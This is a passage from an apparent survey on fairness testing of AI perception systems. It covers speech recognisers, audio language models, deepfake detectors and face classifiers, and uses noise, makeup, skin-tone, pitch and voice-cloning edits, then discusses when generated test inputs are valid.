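AequeVox can also identify words that a recogniser tends to lose. It counts how often each word appears in one recogniser's transcripts of the original recordings, then finds the word's lowest count in the transcripts of the transformed recordings, across all settings of a transformation. If the count falls by more than a chosen limit, AequeVox marks the word as fragile. Suppose "brother" appears 16 times in transcripts of the original recordings and once in transcripts of the noisiest ones, while "nice" falls from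 25 to 23. With a limit of 3, only "brother" is fragile.

To check this, Rajan and colleagues put fragile and robust words into sentences generated by a grammar, such as "Paul adores spoons of cinnamon". A text-to-speech program read 50 sentences of each kind for each recogniser, and the researchers added heavy noise. The numbers of errors were:

| Recogniser | Robust words | Fragile words |
|---|---|---|
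| Microsoft | 0 | 23 |
| Google | 0 | 15 |
| IBM | 21 | 30 |

The method works well for two of the recognisers and less well for IBM's. It can help a developer choose which words to add to the training data. However, the counts come from transcripts, so the program can't determine whether the recogniser identified the word correctly.

### Equal noise on unequal recordings

If a transformation reduces accuracy more for one group than another, the cause may be the recordings rather than the recogniser. Suppose group A's recordings are clean, while group B's already contain noise with a tenth of the power of the speech. If the program adds noise with a tenth of each recording's total power, the speech ends up 10 times as powerful as the noise in A's recordings, but only about 4.8 times as powerful in B's. The same transformation therefore leaves B's recordings with about twice as much noise,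 relative to speech, as A's.

Such differences are common. Lin and colleagues note that data from marginalised groups more often come from echoing rooms and cheap equipment. In AequeVox's own experiments, the Midlands and Nigerian recordings came from separate collections, so they may differ in more than accent. Photographs can also differ between groups. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) reports that images of African Americans were darker on average than images of Caucasians, and that face recognisers made more false matches when skin appeared unusually dark or bright. Darkening every photograph by the same amount would therefore push more of the African American images out of the range in which recognisers work well.

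The same filter can remove more information from some voices than from others, even when recording quality is identical. Women's vocal tracts are shorter on average, which moves the resonances that distinguish vowels to higher frequencies. A low-pass filter at 500 hertz may therefore weaken more of what a recogniser needs in women's speech than in men's. In the RAVDESS tests, this filter caused 45 violations against women and none against men. Lin and colleagues note that the compression used for phone calls similarly degrades women's speech more than men's.

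Whether this counts as unfairness depends on what the test is meant to measure. People are worse served when the recogniser gets their calls wrong, whatever the cause, and Herron and colleagues point out that some groups do use speech recognition in noisier places. A test that removed every difference in recording quality would miss that disadvantage. But to find out whether the recogniser handles a group's voices less well, the tester has to rule out differences in the recordings.

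Current guidance is to measure the noise in every recording before comparing groups at similar noise levels. When Herron and colleagues analysed Fair-speech, they discarded recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels and compared people who differed in only one recorded characteristic. The apparent differences between men and women then largely disappeared, but Black speakers still had higher error rates. Resampling whole speakers, as Lin and colleagues recommend, gives a more realistic margin of error than treating every sentence as independent.

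### Makeup and deepfake detectors

Makeup falls between the two approaches, because it is an everyday condition but also a cue to gender. Pu, Kuan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Evaluation in Deepfake Detection Models using Metamorphic Testing*, drew makeup on faces and tested MesoInception-4, a network that classifies images as real or fake. Their program worked as follows:

1. Locate 68 landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the mouth.
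2. Join the landmarks around the lips, eyes or cheeks into a smooth outline.
3. Fill the outline with a colour.
4. Blur the colour and blend it into the picture.

The metamorphic relation is that makeup shouldn't change the classification. The test set contained 1,930 images with equal numbers of men and women. The fakes came from Face2Face, a program that transfers one person's facial expressions to another. All figures below are percentages.

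| Makeup | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Fakes detected, men | Fakes detected, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Light | 53.2 | 61.4 | 6.5 | 24.3 |
| Medium | 53.9 | 63.4 | 7.8 | 28.1 |
| Heavy | 59.9 | 73.7 | 21.5 | 50.7 |

The detector failed for both sexes. With light makeup, it classified nearly all the fake images of men as real. Lipstick caused most of the drop in accuracy. On its own, it reduced accuracy to 54.8% for men and 61.9% for women, whereas blush or eye makeup alone reduced it by at most about 4 percentage points.

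Light makeup reduced the detector's performance more for men than for women, but the size of the difference depends on the measure. Pu and colleagues define bias as the gap in accuracy, which grew from 3.7 to 8.3 points with light makeup. The figure they discuss, 4.53 points, is the difference between the drops in accuracy for men and women. The share of fakes detected also fell more for men, by about 16 points. The disparity looks smaller in accuracy because accuracy also includes real images, which the detector still classified well.

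Training data alone don't seem to explain the original gap, which was 4.1 points when the detector was trained on unequal numbers of men and women and 4.0 when the numbers were equal. The additional gap could come from the makeup itself. Some of the women may already have been wearing lipstick, in which case the same edit changed their faces less. The coloured patch may also have covered signs of manipulation around the mouth, an area that Face2Face alters. A useful control would repaint the lips in their original colour. If the detector still missed the fakes, the cause would be the repainting rather than the appearance of makeup.

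### Shifting luminance to change skin tone

Muthukumar and colleagues lightened the photographs in the experiment on IBM's gender classifier by editing a single channel of each image. They converted each picture from red, green and blue to YCrCb, a colour space in which Y is luminance, or brightness, and the other two channels describe colour. In their 1,204 portraits of parliamentarians, nearly all the variation in skin tone was in Y, and the colour channels looked much the same for light and dark skin. They preferred this method to GANs, which rarely change one attribute in isolation.

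The simpler of their two procedures has four steps:

1. Find the skin pixels by their colour values.
2. Find the most common luminance among them, and subtract it from the desired one to get the shift δ.
3. Add δ to the luminance values.
4. Set any result below 0 to 0 and any above 255 to 255.

If the most common value is 90 and the target is 150, δ is 60. A highlight at 210 would become 270, so the program caps it at 255, and any detail among the brightest pixels disappears. As printed, the formula also brightens the hair, eyes and background, much as a longer exposure would.

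The second procedure, optimal transport, matches the distribution of luminance in the skin to that of skin in another photograph while changing the picture as little as possible. In effect, it matches pixels by rank. If three skin pixels have values of 80, 90 and 110 and the target values are 140, 150 and 190, the darkest pixel becomes 140 and the brightest becomes 190. The results look more natural, but processing each image took 30 to 60 seconds in 2018, so the researchers used only ten target skin tones.

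The simple shift corrected five errors on dark-skinned women, compared with nine for optimal transport. Darkening had even less effect. Of 296 light-skinned women, the simple shift caused IBM's classifier to misclassify none, and optimal transport caused it to misclassify two. But the classifier had been very confident about almost all of these women, so even a noticeable drop in its score might not have changed its answer.

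*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes a study in which Muthukumar applied the same two methods to an open-source classifier and again found that skin type had a minimal effect. A limitation of both studies is that a face darkened in this way resembles the same face in dimmer light, so a classifier may ignore the edit because it has learned to ignore lighting.

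### Pitch and formants

Men's and women's voices differ mainly in fundamental frequency and formants. The fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Formants are the resonances of the vocal tract and tend to be lower in people with longer tracts. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *No Pitch Left Behind*, edited both to give a speech recogniser more varied training data, and a tester can use the same edits to make counterfactual pairs.

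To change the pitch, their program measures the fundamental frequency throughout a recording, picks a new median, and multiplies every value by

α = new median / old median.

The program draws the new median pitch from a normal distribution with a mean of 250 hertz for a female-sounding voice and 140 for a male-sounding one. For a man with a median of 125 hertz and a target of 250, α, the ratio of the new median to the old, is 2, so a phrase that ranged from 110 to 150 hertz now ranges from 220 to 300. The program then cuts the waveform into short overlapping pieces, places them closer together to raise the pitch, and repeats some of them to keep the original length. The formants stay roughly where they were.

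To change the formants, the program multiplies the playback rate by 1.2 for a female-sounding voice or 0.8 for a male-sounding one. This scales every frequency and changes the duration. The program then restores the original pitch and duration, so only the formants remain shifted. With a factor of 1.2, a resonance at 500 hertz moves to 600.

Shifting a recording's pitch and formants leaves the words, pauses and accent unchanged. It also preserves the speaking style, because multiplying the pitch by a constant keeps the pattern of rises and falls. *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that style matters too, and compares male voices given a woman's speaking style with male voices raised in pitch by four semitones (about 26%). A pair made by shifting pitch and formants therefore tests a recogniser's response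 to those two cues, but not to other differences between men's and women's speech.

The edit may also fail to change how listeners perceive the speaker. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) shifted male and female synthetic voices by two or three semitones to make them sound ambiguous. Of the male-derived voices tested with listeners, only one had an average rating that did not differ significantly from "ambiguous". Raising the pitch from 140 to 250 hertz takes about ten semitones, and larger shifts tend to leave more audible distortion.

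Lin and colleagues warn that distortion from the editing may itself change the output. One precaution is to process the unedited half of the pair as well. *Use of a humanoid robot for auditory psychophysical testing* (2023) did this in a study of how people judge a speaker's gender, running even the clips with no change in pitch or vocal-tract length through the same synthesis program.

A tester can also shift voices in both directions to separate the effect of pitch from that of distortion. Suppose that raising men's pitch increases their word error rate by 5 points, and lowering women's pitch by the same ratio increases theirs by 1 point. Let P be the effect of higher pitch and Q the effect of distortion, assuming that distortion is equally harmful in both directions. Then P + Q = 5 and −P + Q = 1, so P = 2 and Q = 3. Distortion would account for 3 of the 5 points for men.

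Pitch also affects systems that do more than transcribe. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models that accept audio, all available in November 2025. They used 1,370 recordings, matched so that a man and a woman said the same words, and asked the models to choose between terms such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant" for the speaker. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the log odds ratio for professions was 0.63, which means that a speaker's gender multiplied the odds of the stereotypical choice by about 1.9. Three models showed no significant bias, but two of them, Llama-Omni and Voxtral, were also poor at recognising a speaker's gender, which may explain their lack of bias.

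Holtermann and colleagues then shifted the pitch of the recordings and found that the stereotyping changed gradually in strength across the whole range, not only at a boundary between male and female voices. A test that compares one male with one female version of each recording would miss this, so a tester should try several pitches.

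## Synthetic and converted voices

Testers disagree about whether to use synthetic speech in fairness tests, and Rajan and colleagues argue against it. People vary their intonation, loudness and enunciation to convey meaning, and their speech also reflects their age, education and place of origin. In their view, no text-to-speech program reproduces all of this, so testing how a recogniser performs for a group requires recordings of people from that group.

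The argument for synthetic speech is that it gives testers control over the input. A synthesiser can produce the same question, word for word, in a dozen voices and without background noise.

### Text-to-speech, cloning and conversion

Ordinary text-to-speech reads a text in a preset voice. Voice cloning reads it in the voice of a particular person, using a short recording of that person as a sample. Voice conversion starts from a recording instead of a text, and changes the voice while keeping the words and, ideally, the timing. These methods and two specialised kinds of conversion hold different things fixed:

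| Method | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech | Words | Voice, timing, tone, and accent if the preset voices differ in accent |
| Voice cloning | Words | Voice, and as much of the accent and rhythm as the program copies |
| Voice conversion | Words, timing, most of the emotion, often much of the accent | Voice |
| Accent conversion | Words and, ideally, the voice | Pronunciation, sometimes rhythm |
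| Voice-quality conversion | Words, speaker, accent | Breathiness or creakiness |

One cloning program, MegaTTS 3, produced the voices for two of the audits below. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MegaTTS 3*, describe how it works:

1. A network compresses each second of speech into 25 vectors.
2. In training, the program hides part of a recording. A second network has to reconstruct the hidden part from the rest of the recording and from the phonemes (speech sounds) of the hidden words.
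3. To clone a voice, the user supplies a sample and a new text. The second network starts from noise and produces vectors for the new text, as if the speaker in the sample had carried on talking.
4. A decoder turns the vectors into sound.

The network learns an average pronunciation from the phonemes, and the speaker's voice, accent and rhythm from the sample. At each step of generation it combines three predictions, much as InstructPix2Pix does for photographs:

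v = v(∅, ∅) + a_text · [v(p, ∅) − v(∅, ∅)] + a_voice · [v(p, s) − v(p, ∅)],

where p stands for the phonemes, s for the sample and ∅ for a missing input. Jiang and colleagues noticed that raising a_text changes the accent. At low values the pronunciation is faulty, at higher values it matches the speaker's own accent, and at still higher values it approaches the standard pronunciation of the language. They present this as a useful control. For a fairness tester it is also a risk, because a setting that gives clear speech may remove the accent under test.

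### False alarms in 2023

In *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?*, Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023) measured how often synthetic speech leads testers to blame a recogniser for errors it would not make with a human speaker. They took 21,925 sentences from two collections of recorded books, had four synthesisers read each one, and tested five recognisers. A test counted as a false alarm if the recogniser transcribed the human recording correctly, but it and at least one other recogniser got the synthetic one wrong.

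The average word error rate was 27% on synthetic speech and 10% on human speech. Between 21% and 34% of the synthetic recordings caused false alarms, depending on the recogniser. (This leaves out a fifth recogniser, Vosk, which did poorly on some of the human recordings. The paper sometimes describes these figures as shares of the failed tests, but its counts show that they are shares of all synthetic recordings.) Better synthesis helped, as the results for each synthesiser show:

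| Synthesiser | Quality, rated from 1 to 5 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Google TTS | 4.6 | 17% |
| GlowTTS | 4.6 | 24% |
| Festival | 2.2 | 28% |
| eSpeak | 1.6 | 32% |

Many of the errors came from unclear sounds. A weak "r" turned "officers" into "offices", and a swallowed ending turned "asked" into "ask". Others are harder to attribute to the synthesiser. One program pronounced the name Marley differently from the human reader, and the recogniser transcribed it as "Marly". Lau and colleagues count this as a false alarm but note that pronunciation varies with accent. A recogniser that handles only one reader's pronunciation may well fail real people who use another, and a fairness test is supposed to find such failures.

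False alarms can also occur when average error rates are similar. The recogniser wav2vec 2.0 had almost the same word error rate on Google's voice (8.0%) as on the human reader of one collection (7.8%), yet 8.6% of those sentences were false alarms, so it must have done better on the synthetic version of other sentences. Because two voices can produce different transcripts of many sentences even when the recogniser handles both equally well on average, a tester who counts changed pairs should first measure how often the transcripts differ between two voices from the same group.

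Lau and colleagues trained a program to predict which sentences would cause false alarms, and 98.3% of its warnings were correct. The program uses only the text, so it can't detect that one voice is less clear than another. The study did not compare groups of speakers. False alarms create an apparent gap between groups only if they are more common for some groups' voices, which can happen when a synthesiser renders those voices poorly.

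Synthesisers have improved greatly since then. In 2025, a recogniser made errors on 1.82% of the words spoken by MegaTTS 3, compared with 1.94% in human recordings. But clear speech can still sound artificial. Srinivasa Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *The State Of TTS*, asked listeners to tell synthetic speech from human speech and found that claims of human parity often failed. The difference matters little for some tests. When *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) replaced synthetic speech with human recordings, each model's results followed nearly the same pattern.

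### Twelve cloned voices asking for advice

Speech language models take in audio directly instead of working from a transcript, so a speaker's accent or gender can affect the reply. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the speaker's voice changes the quality of advice from three of these models. They wrote 40 questions about situations such as negotiating a salary or looking for housing. They used MegaTTS 3 to synthesize each question, with and without hesitations, in 12 cloned voices, one male and one female for each of six accents. The models gave 2,880 replies in total. The oracle is that replies to the same question should be equally helpful.

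The results depended on how the researchers compared the replies. For three of the comparisons, they used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to judge the replies and did not tell it which voice had asked the question.

| Comparison | Effect of accent on helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Gemini rated each reply from 1 to 5 | Not significant (p = 0.33) |
| Gemini chose the better of two replies | Eastern European voices lost 192 times and won 142 times (p = 0.007) |
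| Gemini chose the best and worst of six replies | No accent differed significantly from US English |
| 18 people chose the best and worst of four replies | Eastern European (p < 0.001) and Chinese (p = 0.004) voices got worse replies than US English voices |

The replies were polite to everyone, and the weaker ones mostly offered generic advice. People preferred the replies given to Indian English voices even over those given to US English voices, so the models did not simply favour native speakers.

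Replies to Eastern European women had the lowest average rating, 3.15, and replies to southern British women had the highest, 3.62. However, each group consists of one woman's cloned voice, so even hundreds of replies don't show whether the models react to her accent or to something else about her voice or its synthesis. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these causes. Cloning several speakers for each accent would help, because differences between speakers with the same accent would show how much the individual voice matters.

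The researchers also checked whether the models understood the questions equally well in every accent. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni transcribed every accent with an error rate between 5.8% and 9.1%, and both had their lowest rate for the Eastern European voices. Misheard words are therefore an unlikely reason for worse advice from those two models. LFM2-Audio had the largest gap in helpfulness, 0.59 points between southern British and Eastern European voices. Its transcription error rate was 15.1% for the southern British voices and 57.4% for the Eastern European ones. It sometimes answered a question instead of transcribing it, which inflates these figures, but it may still have understood some voices less well.

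### Whether the accent reached the models

When asked to name the speaker's accent, the three models answered "mainstream US English" 171 times out of 180. Only 35 answers were right, and always giving the US answer would have got 30 right. The models did better at identifying gender. Qwen3-Omni was right 98.3% of the time and OmniVinci 78.3%, though LFM2-Audio only matched chance.

One possible reason is that the clones had lost much of their accent. The speech recogniser Whisper had a word error rate between 10.8% and 11.5% for each of the six accents. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues take these similar rates as a sign that the recordings are comparable. But recognisers usually make more errors on unfamiliar accents, so one would also expect similar rates if the accents had faded. The paper doesn't report asking listeners whether the clones still sounded Chinese or Indian.

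Other cloning programs do seem to weaken accents. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial programs to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners found the clones easier to understand than the original recordings, and the improvement was larger for accented speakers. With two of the three programs, they also thought clones of accented speakers sounded less like the original person. Both results fit a loss of accent, but part of the improvement may be due to differences in the original recordings, since the accented ones came from a collection of conversations and the standard ones were made for speech synthesis.

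An automatic check would have missed this. Speaker-recognition networks turn a voice into a vector, and testers often use the distance between two vectors to judge whether a clone resembles its original. Yang and colleagues calculated

divergence = average distance from original to clone − average distance between recordings of the original.

With one widely used network, the distance from original to clone was 0.491 for accented speakers and 0.416 for standard ones. But the accented speakers' own recordings also varied more, so the divergence was almost the same, at 0.074 and 0.079. Divergence did not differ reliably between the two groups with any of the five networks, even though listeners heard a difference.

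Alternatively, the accent may be present in the recording but lost inside the model. Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025), in *Speak Your Mind*, encountered this problem with voice quality. They used voice conversion to make speakers sound breathy or creaky, then gave speech models a few seconds of the speech to continue. Neither voice quality had an overall effect on what the models said next. However, the continuations also drifted back towards an ordinary voice, so the researchers suspect the models had not captured the cue well enough to react to it. The speaker's gender had a consistent effect on the text in only one model, VAE-GSLM, which was also the only one that could reproduce different speakers' voices. A finding of no bias may therefore mean only that a model is insensitive to voices, and a model that captures voices better could turn out to be more biased.

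It is also possible that models react to an accent they can't name, as people can. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues favour this explanation for the differences in advice, but speaking speed or an artefact of cloning could produce the same results. Playing the models real recordings with strong accents would narrow down the possibilities. If a model names the accents in those recordings but not in the clones, the cloning program is probably at fault.

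### When the voice and the topic disagree

*Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual test, which changes the voice and keeps the words. The paper keeps the voice, changes the topic, and asks models for the speaker's gender. The oracle is that the answer should not depend on the topic.

The researchers used a language model to write first-person passages on topics that people associate with men, women or neither, and made sure no word revealed the speaker's gender. A text-to-speech program read each passage in a male and a female voice, in English, Spanish and Mandarin, producing 180 recordings.

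Modern synthesisers adapt their delivery to the text, so a voice might sound more feminine when reading about a nursery. The researchers therefore checked the recordings before testing any model. Two gender classifiers identified the intended gender of every recording. Within each voice, the topic had no significant effect on pitch or other gender cues, apart from one small irregularity in Spanish that did not follow the stereotype. This design also avoids the main weakness of the accent study, because it compares recordings in the same voice and the peculiarities of that voice mostly cancel out.

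The table shows how often each model named the wrong gender, in percent. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Voice and topic agree | Neutral topic | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
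| Step-Audio-2 | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Across the three languages, GPT-4o audio misgendered 90% of speakers when the gender suggested by the topic clashed with the voice and 2% when the two matched. Liu and colleagues conclude from the 2% figure that the models detect the speaker's gender and override it. That doesn't follow, because a model that used only the topic would also be right whenever the two match.

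The neutral passages are better evidence, since a model that ignored the voice would be wrong on about half of them. Gemini was wrong on only 3%, so it clearly detects the voice but sometimes overrides it. GPT-4o audio was wrong on 29%, so it makes some use of the voice. GLM-4-Voice was wrong on 48% and seems barely able to distinguish the voices.

The bias also appeared when the models were not asked about gender. The researchers had them summarise each passage in the third person, which usually required a pronoun. Every model used "she" more often for feminine topics than for masculine ones. The difference was about 50 to 60 percentage points for Gemini and Step-Audio-2.

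All five models answer in a fixed voice, whoever is speaking to them, so listening to their voices would have revealed nothing. Liu and colleagues found no reliable shift towards a more feminine or masculine voice, but they point out that three of the models have only one voice and could not have shown a shift.

### Hearing replies to one's own converted voice

In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) used voice conversion to study how people experience such bias. In their main experiment, 24 people read questions aloud and heard replies from an AI system. They did this in their own voice, and also with their speech converted to a man's and a woman's voice with a randomly chosen accent. Another 19 people only listened to recorded exchanges. Everyone rated the replies from 1 to 5.

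People who heard their converted voice rated harmless replies higher than observers did, by 0.46 points for acceptability and 0.47 points for trust. These differences may come from taking part rather than from the conversion. Ratings of questionable replies did not differ significantly overall. In the scenario about renting a home, however, people with converted voices rated the questionable reply 1.17 for acceptability, compared with 2.60 from people using their own voice and 3.44 from observers. This difference is large, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group.

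The researchers had chosen the replies beforehand from the output of three speech language models and assigned them at random, so a participant's voice could not have influenced the reply. Some participants still believed it had, including one who wrote that the AI was "more gentle because I had a more feminine voice". Such comments show how people interpret a reply, but they are a poor test oracle for whether a system treats voices differently.

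The paper also compares the models' replies to a set of cloned voices, using the same 40 questions and six accents as *The Voice Behind the Words*. LFM2-Audio's replies to the Eastern European woman stayed closer to the question than its replies to the Eastern European man (average similarity scores of 0.77 and 0.65), but they were 18 words shorter on average. Whether she was treated better or worse therefore depends on which measure the tester chooses.

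### Which parts of an accent to change

All of these tests assume that the same speech can come from a different speaker. This is reasonable for pitch but harder to justify for accent, which is part of how the words sound. People can read a standard text aloud in any accent, but in everyday life they also use local words. For example, some people in Glasgow call their shopping "the messages", and a voice assistant asked to get the messages may open an inbox.

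A tester can change these features in stages, and each stage answers a different question:

| What differs between the recordings | How to produce it | What a difference in results reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | Voice conversion of one recording | Reaction to the sound of the voice |
| Also pronunciation | Cloning with the same timing for every voice | Reaction to accented sounds |
| Also rhythm and intonation | Cloning with each speaker's own timing | Reaction to the whole accent |
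| Also words | Separate scripts by speakers of each dialect | The service people would get |

Suppose a recogniser's word error rate for a Glaswegian voice is 6% at the first stage, then rises to 9% with the change in pronunciation, 11% with rhythm and intonation, and 18% with vocabulary, while the rate for the comparison voice stays at 6%. A test in which every voice reads the same script would miss the 7 percentage points added by vocabulary, so it would find a gap of 5 points instead of the 12 these speakers would experience. In the last stage the tester can no longer require identical outputs, because the words differ, and has to compare error rates or check whether the system carried out each request.

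The second stage is possible because MegaTTS 3 lets the user control how long each phoneme lasts. But giving every voice the same timing imposes one group's rhythm on the others. Perhaps nobody speaks with Indian pronunciation and British timing, and a system might react to the odd combination rather than to the accent. Giving each voice its own rhythm avoids this problem, but then the tester cannot tell whether sounds or timing caused the result.

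Accent conversion could allow a more direct test by presenting one person's voice in several accents. *Partial Accent-Control Editing in Frozen Speech Representations for Accent Conversion* (2026) notes that fully separating accent from other features is hard to guarantee, because networks learn accent, speaker, words and rhythm from speech in which they are correlated. *FAC-FACodec* (2025) describes a converter with adjustable strength, which would let a tester vary the accent in steps and check whether the output changes steadily, as the Gender Slopes study did with faces. Its evaluation used a classifier to measure accent strength, but only to follow trends, because the classifier might have its own accent biases. Thirteen listeners also rated how close each version sounded to a standard American accent.

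## When a generated input is a valid test case

A pair of edited photographs or synthetic recordings makes a valid fairness test only if it meets four conditions:

- Both inputs are realistic, in the sense that the system could receive something like them in use.
- The protected attribute differs visibly or audibly between them.
- Everything the tester did not mean to change has stayed the same.
- The tester still knows the correct output, or at least knows that it is the same for both inputs.

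Each pair in the table meets three of these conditions and fails the one named on the left:

| Condition | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A crude synthesiser reads a sentence in a male and a female voice, both with a loud metallic buzz | The recogniser makes errors that no real speaker would meet |
| Attribute change | A program raises a man's voice by two semitones, and listeners still hear a man | The output stays the same, and the tester wrongly concludes that the system treats men and women alike |
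| Preservation | An editor turns a smiling woman into a smiling man and adds sunglasses | The tester mistakes a reaction to sunglasses for a reaction to sex |
| Known output | An edit makes a chest X-ray look older, and the organs change with age as they should | The diagnosis changes, and the new one may be right |

An invalid pair can hide unfairness as well as cause a false alarm. The sunglasses could cause a false alarm, or they could hide the detector's bias if it depended on the eyes they now cover.

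### What each check misses

Human ratings can address all four conditions if the tester asks about each one separately. Jung and colleagues did this for two of the conditions, after annotators had rejected more than two thirds of the edited photographs. But people overlook faint traces of editing that a neural network may react to, and they can't judge inputs they don't understand.

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, encountered the second problem while working with a company whose software looks for faults in power lines. The company wanted to know whether software trained on South Korean photographs would work in Canadian weather, so it used InstructPix2Pix to add rain, fog or snow to 847 of the photographs. Two trained labellers could reject white-outs and invented objects, but they could not tell whether a cracked insulator was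 still cracked, so the company's experts had to review every picture the labellers had passed. Only 54.2% of 6,493 edited pictures were valid.

An attribute classifier, a network that predicts sex, race or age, is a cheaper way to check that the protected attribute has changed. It can't show that nothing else changed, and its labels may differ from people's. *How Private is Private?* (2026) compares programs designed to disguise faces while preserving attributes such as age and sex. Across all the programs, the automatic and human scores for preserving attributes had a rank correlation of 0.76, so the automatic score was a fair guide to which programs did better. But it was a poor guide to how well one program, CIAGAN, did, since the automatic score was 0.468 and the score from human raters was 0.159.

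Researchers usually check that an edited face still shows the same person by comparing the vectors that a face recogniser produces for the original and edited pictures. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an identity score of 95.1% for one editing method, which also produced the intended attribute in 99.8% of cases. Another method scored slightly lower on both measures but made more realistic pictures. A high identity score is weak evidence that the rest of the picture was preserved, because developers train face recognisers to ignore expression, glasses and lighting, and changes in these cause false alarms in a smile detector.

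The equivalent check for speech is to transcribe both recordings with a second recogniser and compare the words. If that recogniser transcribes an accent poorly, the check will reject valid recordings of that accent. Vectors from speaker-recognition networks have a different weakness, since they did not reveal the faded accents that Yang and colleagues' listeners heard.

Some measures of realism describe only whole sets of images. The Fréchet inception distance, for example, compares the statistics of two sets using features from a neural network, so a few ruined images among thousands barely affect it. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) uses this distance along with other measures. It also uses vision-language models instead of people to rate the images, which saves labour but adds the models' own errors. Automatic scores can miss obvious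 flaws, as DistroFair's scores did with objects pasted into street scenes.

### Automatic validators in 2022

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles a system's training data. Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared two such detectors with human judgement in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. The images came from five generators built to test accuracy, and no protected attribute was involved. The classifier under test had given each image a different label from the one its generator assigned.

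Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the available labels. This is a weaker requirement than realism. A digitally altered photograph of a dog may look unrealistic and still clearly show a dog.

Both detectors rely on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. One of them, SelfOracle, works as follows:

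1. Train the autoencoder on the same images as the classifier under test.
2. Measure how far each rebuilt training image differs from the original.
3. Fit a gamma distribution to these errors and find the limit that only 0.01% of training images should exceed.
4. Reject any generated image whose error is above the limit.

The other detector, DAIV, sets its limit with the help of unrelated images, such as pictures of clothing when the classifier reads digits.

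Two of 220 online workers looked at each generated image and chose a label or marked it as invalid. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two disagreed. The table gives averages over the generators, in percent:

| Images | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept their label | SelfOracle agreed with people | DAIV agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96 | 79 | 83 | 67 |
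| House numbers (SVHN) | 81 | 38 | 76 | 70 |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 88 | 93 | 87 | 87 |

Overall, the detectors accepted 84% of the images and matched people's judgments 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a program that approved every image would have matched people's judgments about 88% of the time, because people accepted most of the images. SelfOracle rejected only 29 of the 95 images that people found invalid. All 29 were house numbers from one generator, DeepJanus, and SelfOracle also rejected 46 of that generator's images that people could read.

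The training data helps explain these errors. MNIST digits all have black backgrounds, so a greyish background produces a large rebuilding error even if the digit is clear. For one generator that made backgrounds greyish, SelfOracle rejected 60 readable digits and accepted all 18 that people considered invalid. On ImageNet, neither detector rejected any images, because an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs can rebuild almost anything.

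Neither detector checks whether the correct label has changed. The generator Sinvad started from house numbers showing a 5. People recognised 90% of its results as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. If the classifier read one of the others as a 1, it may well have been right. The same problem would arise in a fairness test of a smile detector if an edit meant to change a face's gender also removed the smile.

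For this reason, Maryam and colleagues relied on 364 people instead of automatic validators to judge validity. In one experiment, a diffusion model altered pictures of teddy bears until a classifier misclassified them. People judged 92% of these pictures valid, but only 49% of the valid ones still showed a teddy bear.

### A perfect score from black images

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators, again in tests of accuracy. Its main measure was the share of original images for which a generator found at least one version that the classifier got wrong. On ImageNet, Sinvad scored 100% and the other three scored between 32% and 43%. But Sinvad's autoencoder could not handle large photographs, and its output included plain black images, so ranking the generators by the failures they found would have put a broken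 generator first.

Mzoughi and colleagues also measured naturalness using LPIPS, the distance between a neural network's representations of the original and generated images, where lower values count as more natural. They report that generators that found more failures tended to make less natural images. Their ImageNet results fit this pattern, with Sinvad at 0.94 and the others between 0.22 and 0.44. But on handwritten digits, AdvGAN had both the highest failure rate (99.1%) and the most natural images (0.12).

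LPIPS is a doubtful measure of realism for fairness tests because it measures how similar an edited image is to the original. A convincing change of sex therefore worsens the score, while a small but impossible defect, such as a doubled earlobe, barely affects it. Mzoughi and colleagues acknowledge that other measures of naturalness might give contradictory results.

### Telling real X-rays from generated ones

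Another way to check realism is to train a network to separate real images from generated ones. If it can't do better than chance, the generator has probably left few obvious traces. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) used this check in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, which studies whether networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays react to a patient's self-reported race.

Neural networks can detect race in a chest X-ray, but people can't, so human raters can't confirm that an edit has changed it. Ma and colleagues edited X-rays with a diffusion model and used a race classifier to check the results. The classifier predicted the intended race for 88.7% to 93.7% of the generated images, depending on the race and the data set.

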